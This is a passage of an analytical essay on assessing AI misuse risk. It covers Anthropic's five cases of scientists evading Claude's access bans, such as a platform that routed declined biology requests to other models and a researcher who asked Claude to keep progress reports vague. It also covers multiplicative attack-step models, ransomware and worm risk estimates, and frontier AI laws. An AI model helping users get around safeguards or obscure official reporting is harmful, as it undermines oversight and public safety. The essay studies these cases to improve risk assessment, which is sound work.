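Anthropic found the cases among accounts that had got around its ban on use in certain countries. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and it does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. In outline, the cases were:

| Case | User | Models | Effect of Claude's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers using an unauthorised platform | Claude and other companies' models | Blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit related documents |
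| 2 | One researcher, over several weeks | Only Anthropic's weakest class of models | Confined the work to those models |
| 3 | A customer of an unauthorised reseller | Claude Opus 5 | Allowed the user to draft a whole grant application |
| 4 | A researcher with state support | Claude, version not given | Let most of the work proceed |
| 5 | A researcher in a national programme | Claude, version not given | Let most of the work proceed |

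The first case, which involved the most services, was a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions. If Claude declined a request, the platform could send it to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and told the other companies, but the operator returned within days.

In the second case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning studies, analysing data and writing up results. Anthropic thinks this helped the researcher only a little, mostly with clerical work, and much less than its stronger models would have. An assessor who tested only the strongest model would have missed this case, but the case posed little danger if Anthropic is right. It therefore supports strict safeguards on the leading models.

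The third user produced a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan, in about an hour. That saved a trained scientist a lot of work, but the scientist would still have needed funding and a suitable laboratory to do the research.

The fourth case comes closest to Sandbrink's combination, because the researcher used a general language model to help build a specialised design tool. The stated aim was to develop medicines, though some of the compounds could also be harmful. In the fifth case, the researcher did similar work and told Claude to keep some descriptions in official progress reports vague.

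Anthropic had designed Claude's safeguards to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons. By that standard they did not fail in the last two cases, where the users were experts working on new compounds. The company had built its defence around one well-known threat, and it did not cover other worrying uses. Anthropic now thinks that no automatic filter can reliably separate good from bad purposes in such technical work, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

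News coverage made the safeguards look both more successful and more necessary than the report does. According to the subtitle of *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Anthropic "blocked five concerning chats", but in three of the cases Claude did much or all of what the users wanted before Anthropic banned the users. KEYT, an American television station, described about 35 research efforts as potentially concerning. Anthropic counted these efforts in a review of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for misuse, but Anthropic did not say how many.

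### How much the cases prove

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researchers' earlier publications, funding and institutions, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. A military institute's involvement is not enough to show a connection, since the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

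The users' secrecy looks suspicious, and Koblentz accepts that it can be a sign of a weapons programme. But scientists in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude have to get around the company's restrictions to use it at all, whatever they are working on. The value of such a clue depends on how much more often it would appear in a weapons programme than in ordinary research:

odds of a weapons link after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue in a weapons programme ÷ chance of the clue in ordinary research)

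If nearly every user in a blocked country has to hide their location, the fraction is close to 1 and the clue provides almost no evidence. The vague progress reports may be better evidence, but a national laboratory could have many reasons to withhold details.

Anthropic points out that a sophisticated weapons programme would make its work look legitimate, and might not tell its scientists what the work was for. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A harmless-looking request is therefore neither proof of innocence nor a sign of guilt. If honest and dishonest research look the same in Claude's records, no one can use those records to distinguish them.

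Others doubt the whole account. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic keeps making claims "that cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair, because outsiders cannot check the conversations, and Anthropic did not say which competing model received the declined requests in the first case or whether that model answered them. Other companies published evidence of similar attacks after the GTG-1002 cyberattack, but Anthropic says it was the first private company to publish evidence of potential biological misuse on its platform.

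However, Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the names, because publishing them could have exposed scientists who may have done nothing wrong. The company also has a commercial interest in selling verified access, which its report recommends. But the report includes embarrassing details, such as the banned operator's quick return, and states that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Anthropic would probably have left those out if it only wanted to exaggerate the danger. Letting an independent body examine the records in confidence would answer much of the criticism without publicly naming anyone.

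Anthropic published the cases partly because it finds its own tests inconclusive. Tests of its 2025 models clearly showed that the models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. The company cannot say the same about its current models. Even a clear result would show only what a model can do, not whether anyone would use it to develop a weapon.

The cases leave that gap open because Anthropic has no comparison with similar scientists working without Claude, so its estimates of uplift are informed guesses. It also reported no harm. The cases do show that trained scientists want these models enough to break the rules, which the novice trials could not have shown. The tests measure ability without involving real users, whereas a trial with experienced scientists could measure how much they gain from the models, though it could not measure their intent.

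Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases. He was more worried that no US government policy requires developers to assess leading general models or biological models for such dangers. If Anthropic had not published the cases, only the company and those it informed would have known about them.

### DNA orders and other controls outside the model

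In an attack tree for a biological weapon, design and production would both be necessary. A control on production could therefore stop an attempt regardless of which AI models, if any, had helped with the design, including models the assessors had never tested.

Many commercial suppliers of made-to-order synthetic DNA voluntarily screen orders by checking the customer and the requested sequence. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that governments should make screening mandatory, because anyone turning a digital design into a physical agent needs DNA. The National Academies committee also considered screening an important checkpoint.

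According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a US government policy of 5 November 2026 requires everyone who receives federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and what they order. The duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models or design tools.

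The policy depends on federal funding, so it does not cover every buyer. Teran (2026) explains in *AIxBio Horizon Scan* that a bill introduced in the Senate in February would require suppliers to screen orders regardless of who pays for them. Analysts doubt that the bill's approach, which relies on similarity to known threats, will be enough as design tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests in which upgraded screening software detected some AI-altered designs, but says the methods will need continual updating.

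A second US policy, from July 2026, restricts high-risk research itself. It applies when scientists plan to make or modify certain dangerous agents, including ones they first designed on a computer. Purely computational work is mostly exempt unless it involves an organisation or country of concern. Both policies focus on the step where a design is physically made, which is sensible if production is still the main obstacle.

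Teran reports that the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what automated laboratories can do is a significant constraint, which is probably true for now. In one collaboration, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments through an automated laboratory, but such laboratories can generally handle only particular kinds of work and lack a human researcher's flexibility. If they become more versatile, they will need controls of their own.

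DNA screening would hinder the people in Anthropic's cases less than a novice working alone. Scientists at an established institution may already have materials, equipment and permission to order more, and a foreign state can set its own rules for its laboratories. For them, oversight of the research and the institution matters more. A threat model that includes the physical steps still has to specify who is taking them, because the same checkpoint can hinder some people much more than others.

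RAND's August 2026 proposal, which Axios summarises, combines nine measures covering access to sensitive information and materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Axios points out that restricting what is publicly available could slow scientific progress. Guerra suggested tiered access, which would reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. Controls on physical production can also slow research, since nearly everyone who orders DNA is doing ordinary science, but they leave scientists free to use any software.

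## What the cases share and where they differ

In some of these cases one technique removed the main obstacle, while in others several tools each made the work a little easier. Simple arithmetic shows that either pattern can make a harm much more likely, and that someone who tests one step at a time can easily miss the small contribution of each tool.

### Multiplying the steps

If a sequence needs every step to succeed, and the steps are independent of one another, then:

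chance of success = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 × … × chance of the last step

Take an abstract task with five steps, A to E, which has nothing to do with any harm:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| A becomes certain | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| D rises to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9% |
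| All five rise modestly | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 8.4% |

A tool that perfects step A hardly helps, because that step rarely fails. Step D is the bottleneck. Making a step certain to succeed divides the overall chance of success by that step's current chance, so the overall chance is multiplied by 1.1 for A and by 10 for D.

Modest gains at every step raise the overall chance of success 4.7-fold, almost as much as the large gain at D, even though no step improves by more than half. An evaluator who flagged a tool only when it doubled the chance of success at some step would flag nothing here.

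The result is the same whether five tools each improve one step or one general model improves all five. Judging the steps separately is a mistake that an assessor can make as easily with a single model as with a combination of tools.

At least one company has used a standard close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that sets its risk thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The company tests this by asking whether the model uniquely enables an essential part of the pathway. This test would catch a model that alone made step D possible, but it could miss one that helped a little with every step. The framework does consider combinations, since it allows for other tools an attacker might use alongside the model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) objects to a similar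 standard for biological software, arguing that a tool can matter by making several steps easier even if it does not transform the whole sequence by itself.

### When multiplication misleads

People can often retry a failed step. Someone who could attempt step D five times, with an independent 10% chance each time, would have a 41% chance of completing it. That would raise the chance of completing the whole task from 1.8% to 7.4% without any improvement in skill. Retries on a computer take little time, though a failed attempt may alert the defenders. In a laboratory, each retry can take days or weeks.

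There may also be more than one way to do a step. If two independent routes work with chances a and b, and an attacker can try both:

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to the way intruders first get into a network, because either a phishing email or an unpatched flaw can be enough. They warn that multiplying the probabilities along only one route understates the risk when others exist. The formula also illustrates Schneier's point that blocking one route may help a defender little. If two routes each work 60% of the time, together they give an attacker an 84% chance of success, and closing one only lowers that to 60%.

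The assumption that the steps are independent is also often wrong, since people who are good at one step tend to be good at the next. In the Active Site trial, multiplying the success rates for the three core tasks predicts that 1 to 2% of participants would complete all three, but about 6% did.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model biological risk from actors who differ in ability. They assume that more powerful actors are rare and have a better chance of succeeding at each step. When an attack requires many steps, so few weak actors complete it that the most likely culprit is a powerful one, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who can finish. This is a theoretical result, not a finding about real attackers,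 but it explains why the same tool can matter a great deal for one group and hardly at all for another.

The chance of a single success is also the wrong quantity for harms that accumulate. For the sexual images on X, the chance that any one request would work mattered less than the number of requests, which grew enormously because the tool was free and came with an audience. For harms like this one, an assessor needs a different formula:

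expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × average harm per success

If AI tripled the number of attempts but halved each attempt's chance of success, expected harm would rise by half. AI would appear to reduce harm in a test that measured only success rates.

### Published risk models

Nuclear engineers were calculating risk in this way by 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic study of the probability of reactor accidents. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an article by the research organisation SaferAI, seemingly minor events turned out to contribute more to the risk than the catastrophic failures that regulators had concentrated on. Critics attacked the study's numbers, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island that year unfolded through minor events of this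 kind.

SaferAI wants to do the same for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. In its most detailed example, which it describes in full, a criminal gang attacks a small company using ransomware (malware that locks up data until the victim pays).

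Without AI, the attack has nine uncertain steps. Murray and colleagues put the most likely chance of success at between 50% and 90% for each, which multiplies to 6.4% for the whole attack. They then bring in volume:

10 gangs × 200 attempts a year each × 6.4% × about $0.8 million per success = about $102 million a year

This sequence has no step like D in the abstract example. Making its hardest step certain to succeed would only double the gangs' success rate, to about 13%. Raising the chance of every step by a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%, would increase the rate slightly more, to 15%. Someone who tested each step separately might dismiss a one-tenth gain as noise.

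To estimate what AI adds, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed at each step using a model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The experts answered twice, with a discussion in between. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried it on a single step.

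The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. Where the team could compare human and simulated estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total damage far more than the simulated ones did.

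With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but those decreases are probably not real, because they arose partly from the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the figures they started from. The factor that contributed most to the increases differed between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

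The results are also extremely uncertain. For the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' estimates of annual damage range from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, even after excluding the most extreme 10% of results. SaferAI has not checked the models against real incidents, assumes defences stay the same as AI improves, and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

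A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubted that multiplying narrow estimates was worthwhile. The commenter argued that attacks become more common when they pay well and that defenders spend more when they lose too much money, and preferred to ask experts directly for the total damage. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. It hopes to try both methods and compare them. The commenter is probably right that experts' direct estimates would capture effects that the multiplication leaves out. But a single total would not help a reader judge whether an assessment concentrates on the right step.

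The step that needs attention can also change. According to the article, the ransomware gangs without AI found it harder to gain higher privileges on a computer than to spread to other computers, but with late-2025 AI, spreading became the harder step. This finding is fragile because the full paper's most likely values without AI, 70% for gaining privileges and 65% for spreading, already make spreading the harder step. The apparent change therefore seems to depend on how the team handled uncertainty.

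Different attacks have different bottlenecks too. Anterola and colleagues point out that SaferAI's experts expected AI to help most with getting into a network and running malicious code. On AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, the models had the most trouble moving between machines and getting data out.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes a threat that does depend mainly on one famous capability. A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the main obstacle to a very destructive one is what they call an "elite exploit", which works against widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no action by the victim. They and the people they surveyed broadly agreed that developing such an exploit is much harder than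 the other tasks, in many cases by a factor of ten or more.

A leak in April 2017 provides some support. A group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed. The leak removed the hardest step, and within two months attackers had used the exploits in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. But states have carried out the recent major worm attacks, so the episode is weaker evidence of what amateurs would do with such an exploit.

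The survey's respondents considered a scenario in which a freely available model let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Each round had only about 20 respondents, and the last ended before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert did not expect AI to reach this level until 2031, a date that Halstead and Righetti now consider too late. Testing a model closely for one capability makes sense for this threat.

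Anterola and colleagues reach a different picture of cyber risk as a whole. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks, and that 73% of this would come from common, low-skill attacks such as phishing and email fraud. They acknowledge that low-skill attacks dominate because of how they chose to divide existing damage between types of attack, so the percentage is less informative than it looks. It still shows how a model famous for finding software flaws could cause most of its harm through phishing and other low-skill attacks.

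### The cases side by side

The table compares nine of the cases. The last column gives a judgement of how focusing on the headline technique affected the view of the risk.

| Case | Headline technique | Other parts | Likely bottleneck | Evidence | Effect of the focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup fraud, 2024 | Deepfake video | Email, messaging, payment rules, bank accounts | Persuading the employee | Good on events, weak on what the deepfake added | Unclear |
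| Facebook's 2020 rule | AI video of false speech | Simple edits, captions, reused footage | Reaching people who will believe it | Detailed outside reviews of a few posts | Understated simple fakes |
| 2024 elections | Political deepfakes | Editing, translation, distribution | Reaching and persuading voters | Incomplete counts | Overstated deepfakes, understated less obvious uses of AI |
| Grok, 2025–26 | AI image editing | Social network, photographs, free access | Ease of use and access to an audience | Good samples of images, no count of victims | Right about the danger, understated the scale |
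| GTG-1002, 2025 | An AI model that hacks | Public tools, custom software, human operators | Skilled labour | One company's records | Tests of single steps would have understated it |
| Claude-assisted cyberattacks, 2025–26 | The most capable models | Weaker models, ready-made frameworks, stolen passwords | Varies; often finding a weakness to exploit | Cases that one company selected | Understated weaker models |
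| Zero Energy test, 2026 | The leading model | Standard tools, a foothold in the network | Access to a sufficiently capable model | Repeated tests without active defenders | Justified, if the test covers a whole network |
| Active Site trial, 2025 | A chatbot that advises novices | Laboratory, materials, practice | Manual skill and correct advice | Randomised trial with nine completions | Forecasters overstated novices' success |
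| Anthropic's biology cases, 2025–26 | A chatbot that advises novices | Trained scientists, institutions, design tools | Making and testing designs | One company's account, no known harm | Understated use by experts; effect on risk unknown |

Assessments with a narrow focus tended to overstate the risk when the technique improved a step that people could already do easily, as with election fakes that a photo editor could have made. They tended to understate it when the technique was only one of several routes, or when the other parts greatly increased the number of attempts. In the Zero Energy test, however, the leading model was decisive.

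The table cannot show how often narrow assessments fail. The cases are well documented, and several became famous because something surprising happened. An assessment that looked at one technique and got the risk right would attract much less attention.

The wording of an assessment's question also affects the verdict. Facebook's rule was reasonably well suited to preventing deepfakes of speech, and it looks poor only as a rule against deceptive video. The Active Site trial answered its question about novices with chatbots, and the fact that trained scientists also use chatbots does not make it a bad trial.

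### Harm, tests and trials

The three fields differ most in whether the harm has already happened. Synthetic media and cybercrime already have victims, losses and court cases. Investigators usually lack a comparison without AI, so they can describe a fraud in detail and still not know what the deepfake contributed. But more incidents can correct a bad estimate. If SaferAI's ransomware model predicts far too many successful attacks, insurers and the police could in principle show that it is wrong.

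Biology has no such check. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their formula to it but stopped without producing a number, because the modern record has no successful sophisticated attacks from which to estimate the number of attempts, their chance of success or the harm they would do. Experts can make careful guesses about each step, but they have no data to test them against. The evidence is mainly trials with safe materials and reports of research that may have been harmless.

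The lack of attacks is only partly reassuring. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 61% chance of not happening in 50 years. We therefore cannot tell from a clean record whether a risk is very small or would justify considerable expense if the harm were large enough.

In cyberattacks, a single model now covers more of the steps than in the other two fields. Every step inside a network happens in software, so a model can check immediately whether a step worked and can often retry it. The steps also require related skills, so a better model is likely to improve many of them together. Those gains multiply, as in the last row of the abstract example.

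Laboratory work limits that effect in biology. In the abstract example, if D were a physical step that AI could not improve, perfecting the other four steps would raise the chance of success to at most 10%. That is still low, but it is more than five times the starting chance, so improving the other steps can still be harmful even if the bottleneck stays the same.

Anterola and colleagues think AI already helps so much with the early, informational steps that further progress there may add little. In their view, gains in the physical steps would matter much more, and they expect laboratory automation and better design tools to weaken the barriers to those steps. They also note that the available tests measure the informational steps best.

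## Why assessments settle on one technique

Biology tests concentrate on the informational steps partly because those steps are easy to score. Ease of scoring is one of five explanations for why assessments settle on a single technique. Several may apply to the same assessment, but some have much better evidence than others.

### Memorable dangers

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, found that this usually works, because common things tend to come to mind easily. But other factors also affect what comes to mind, and they cause predictable mistakes. For example, people tend to think more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. The opposite is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter.

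Assessors may likewise think of a danger with a name and a vivid image, such as a deepfake, sooner than a spoofed email, and may therefore overestimate how likely it is. The best evidence for this is the interviews by Daepp and colleagues in Taiwan and India, where the word "deepfakes" influenced what fact-checkers and officials prepared for. The 1973 experiments did not involve professional risk assessors, who have data and colleagues to correct them.

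Researchers could test this explanation by giving two groups of assessors the same loss figures, but using a technique's famous name with only one group. If both groups ranked the dangers alike, the name would not be the cause.

The idea that assessors focus on attacks they remember doesn't easily fit biology, where they worry a great deal about AI-assisted attacks although there are no known examples. Perhaps an easily imagined attack has the same effect as a remembered one. But if imagined attacks count too, the explanation fits almost any focus, which makes it hard to refute.

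### One model is easier to score

A tester can give every model the same questions about one technique and compare the scores. Combinations of tools are harder to test because there are so many. Testing 20 tools individually takes 20 tests, but those tools form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. An expert could rule out most of these as pointless, but the result would then depend on the expert's choices.

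*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a related difference between two traditions. Safety engineers usually assess a system in the setting where people will use it, which the paper calls "downstream" safety. For a self-driving car, they consider the road layout, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced AI models is mostly "upstream", which means testing what a model can do regardless of the application, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb. Testers can do this before a model's release, when nobody yet knows who will misuse it or with what other tools.

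The history of testing fits this explanation. AISI began with questions and puzzles and later built whole simulated networks. Time and money matter too, as SaferAI's slow and expensive expert survey showed. If difficulty is the main cause, assessors should broaden their tests as better methods become available, as AISI did. If an assessor had a cheap and reliable test of a whole sequence but kept using single-model scores, that would be evidence against this explanation.

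This is probably the best explanation for narrow capability evaluations. It applies less directly to rules such as Meta's, although Meta said it chose videos of speech partly because it could detect them most reliably.

### Developers answer for their own models

A developer can retrain its model, filter requests and ban accounts. It cannot control a rival's model, a public hacking tool or a bank's payment rules, and it often cannot see how people use them. When Anthropic found a platform that could pass declined biology requests to other companies' models, it could only warn those companies.

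Developers may also have a reason not to test combinations of tools. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company has an incentive to find dangerous answers from its own model, because it can fix them and avoid bad publicity. But if the company built the strongest attack it could from several tools and found that its model helped, it might have no fix and would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model useful to attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of testing.

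If control over the model were the main reason for the narrow focus, testers who own no model would look more widely. Some do, such as AISI and the researchers who showed that people could misuse combinations of safe models. But Active Site, a nonprofit, gave its novices only general chatbots, while OpenAI, a developer, includes an attack from start to finish in its definition of "Critical" cyber risk. Control over the model probably explains companies' choice of safeguards better than it explains what outside researchers test.

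### Laws need a definable subject

A law has to make clear whom it applies to. A duty on everyone who contributes to a harmful combination of tools could cover almost any software company, and few of them could tell in advance whether it applied. Legislators have instead relied on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. The main laws now stand as follows:

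- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the threshold.
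- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.
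- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally defined large developers by compute, but amendments signed in March 2026 adopted California's revenue test instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The duties are similar to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and that large ones must register with a new state office and help pay for it.
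- Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, has substantially the same core requirements. Large developers must publish their plans from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From then on they must also hire an independent auditor every year, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

SB 53 is good evidence that a clear subject matters to legislators. A state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

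But legislators also narrowed the law for political reasons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes made to address opponents' concerns, including dropping independent audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removing models below the compute threshold. New York's original act covered "distilled" models, smaller ones that developers train to imitate a larger one, but the final version left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators were evidently able to write broader definitions.

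Compute is also a less reliable measure than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers chose the 10²⁶ threshold "rather arbitrarily". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regulator has an independent technical way to check the compute that developers report. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing threshold counts *inference*, the computing a model does when someone uses it, even though more inference can give a smaller model frontier capabilities.

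Specialised tools can fall below the thresholds too. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that the European Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, because EU law allows the Commission to add models on other grounds. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that only one of the Commission's criteria concerns compute. The American laws don't let regulators add models this way.

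A law needs a definable subject, but that subject does not have to be a large model above a compute threshold. The EU regulation that left the 10²⁵ compute threshold unchanged came into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* describes this ban as depending on what a system produces.

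A threshold for large models determines who must assess risks, so it does not necessarily narrow the range of risks they must consider either. EU providers must consider risks from a model's use as well as its development, and the codes of practice are supposed to cover how risks arise along the whole "value chain". The American laws exclude harm involving a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

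The American definition of catastrophic risk is narrower in other ways. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The GTG-1002 intrusions would probably not qualify, since people approved the main steps and nobody has reported damage on that scale. Hundreds of separate email frauds would probably not qualify either, whatever they cost in total.

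### Attention

A dramatic capability can bring a developer customers and investors. Critics can win an audience by warning about it or debunking it, and the press can report both. This attention can distort assessments even if nobody lies, because researchers and funders tend to choose topics that people are already discussing.

The evidence is mostly circumstantial. Hong Kong's police said they had publicised the Arup case partly because it was the first of its kind there. After the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, criticised the policy discussion's focus on "frontier models". It also said the discussion increasingly looked like "safety washing", which is an accusation about motives rather than a measurement of them.

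Some developers have also published findings that make their technology look less dramatic. Anthropic stressed that attackers used familiar methods, and OpenAI gave one influence operation its lowest impact rating. A better test would compare press coverage and research funding for cases that did similar damage with and without a striking use of AI. If both kinds of case received similar attention, this explanation would fail. For now, it is plausible but has the weakest support of the five.

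### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay offers a further reason for the narrow focus. If safety belonged to the model, they write, companies could confidently decide whether a model was safe to release, researchers could look for technical fixes, and it would be fairly clear who was responsible for a failure. They think this is convenient for everyone but wrong. Their argument has roughly five steps:

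1. For most kinds of misuse, whether an output is harmful depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model usually does not know what that will be, and a malicious user can avoid telling it.
3. The model can therefore prevent the harmful uses only by refusing harmless requests that look the same.
4. Refusing all such requests would usually cost too much.
5. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model.

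A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model that writes the email never sees. To avoid writing phishing emails, the model would have to stop writing ordinary ones too, whereas an email scanner can check the link.

They make a similar point about propaganda. Even a model that refused to write anything false could accurately summarise news stories, and a propagandist could then add misleading context. They cite social media research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

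The first step has exceptions, including child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. The fourth step depends on how much society would lose from a refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without consent as an exception, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether someone has consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nudity, because society loses much less from that than from blocking all email. The Grok episode supports their view, since refusing to sexualise photographs of real people would have prevented the abuse on X with little loss to society.

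The second step is weaker than it was in 2024. A model that writes one email has little information about the email's purpose, but an AI agent that spends days breaking into a network has access to the targets, the passwords and the stolen data. It may still be unable to determine whether the network's owner has authorised a security test. The second step is stronger in biology, because Anthropic doubts that automatic filters can distinguish good purposes from bad ones in advanced research.

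The essay's conclusion also gives developers more to do than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor favour monitoring, because an analyst who can see hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model judging one request at a time. They also want testers to look for early signs that AI can automate a complete cyberattack, which is close to what AISI now does. Their strongest claim is therefore that a safe model is not enough. The model may still be the right place to start, and the reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* is right that the best place for a safeguard varies.

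### What marginal risk adds

Narayanan and Kapoor's second recommendation is to measure marginal risk, or how much risk a model adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a framework for doing this with models that anyone can download. It asks an assessor to do six things:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
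2. Establish how much risk exists without the model.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. That did not make the six wrong, but they could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk. This suggests that assessments often left out the context in which a technique is used, though the sample was small and the researchers chose it themselves.

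Their own assessments varied with the type of harm. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, because older tools already helped with this and defenders could use AI too. They found considerable added risk of sexual images made without consent, because the models made it much easier for people without expertise to produce images of a particular person.

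The verdict on images has held up well. The verdict on software flaws relied on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption now looks doubtful, because in November 2026 British officials reported a rise in AI-driven attacks.

The result of a marginal-risk assessment also depends on what the model is compared with. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the expected harm, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the harm by 2.6. An assessor who compares each model only with its predecessor will miss the cumulative increase. The framework also cannot account for "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody has thought of yet, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

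### The case for a narrow focus

Concentrating on the leading model can be reasonable, even if none of the five explanations for it is flattering. The best defence has three parts, which apply to different harms.

**Waiting for evidence of actual harm would be a terrible policy when the harm could be catastrophic.** A small chance of a catastrophe can matter more than many ordinary crimes. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the estimated chance of a major outbreak in 2028 was 0.4 percentage points higher in a scenario where chatbots greatly helped novices. If such an outbreak killed, say, a million people, that increase would mean 4,000 expected deaths.

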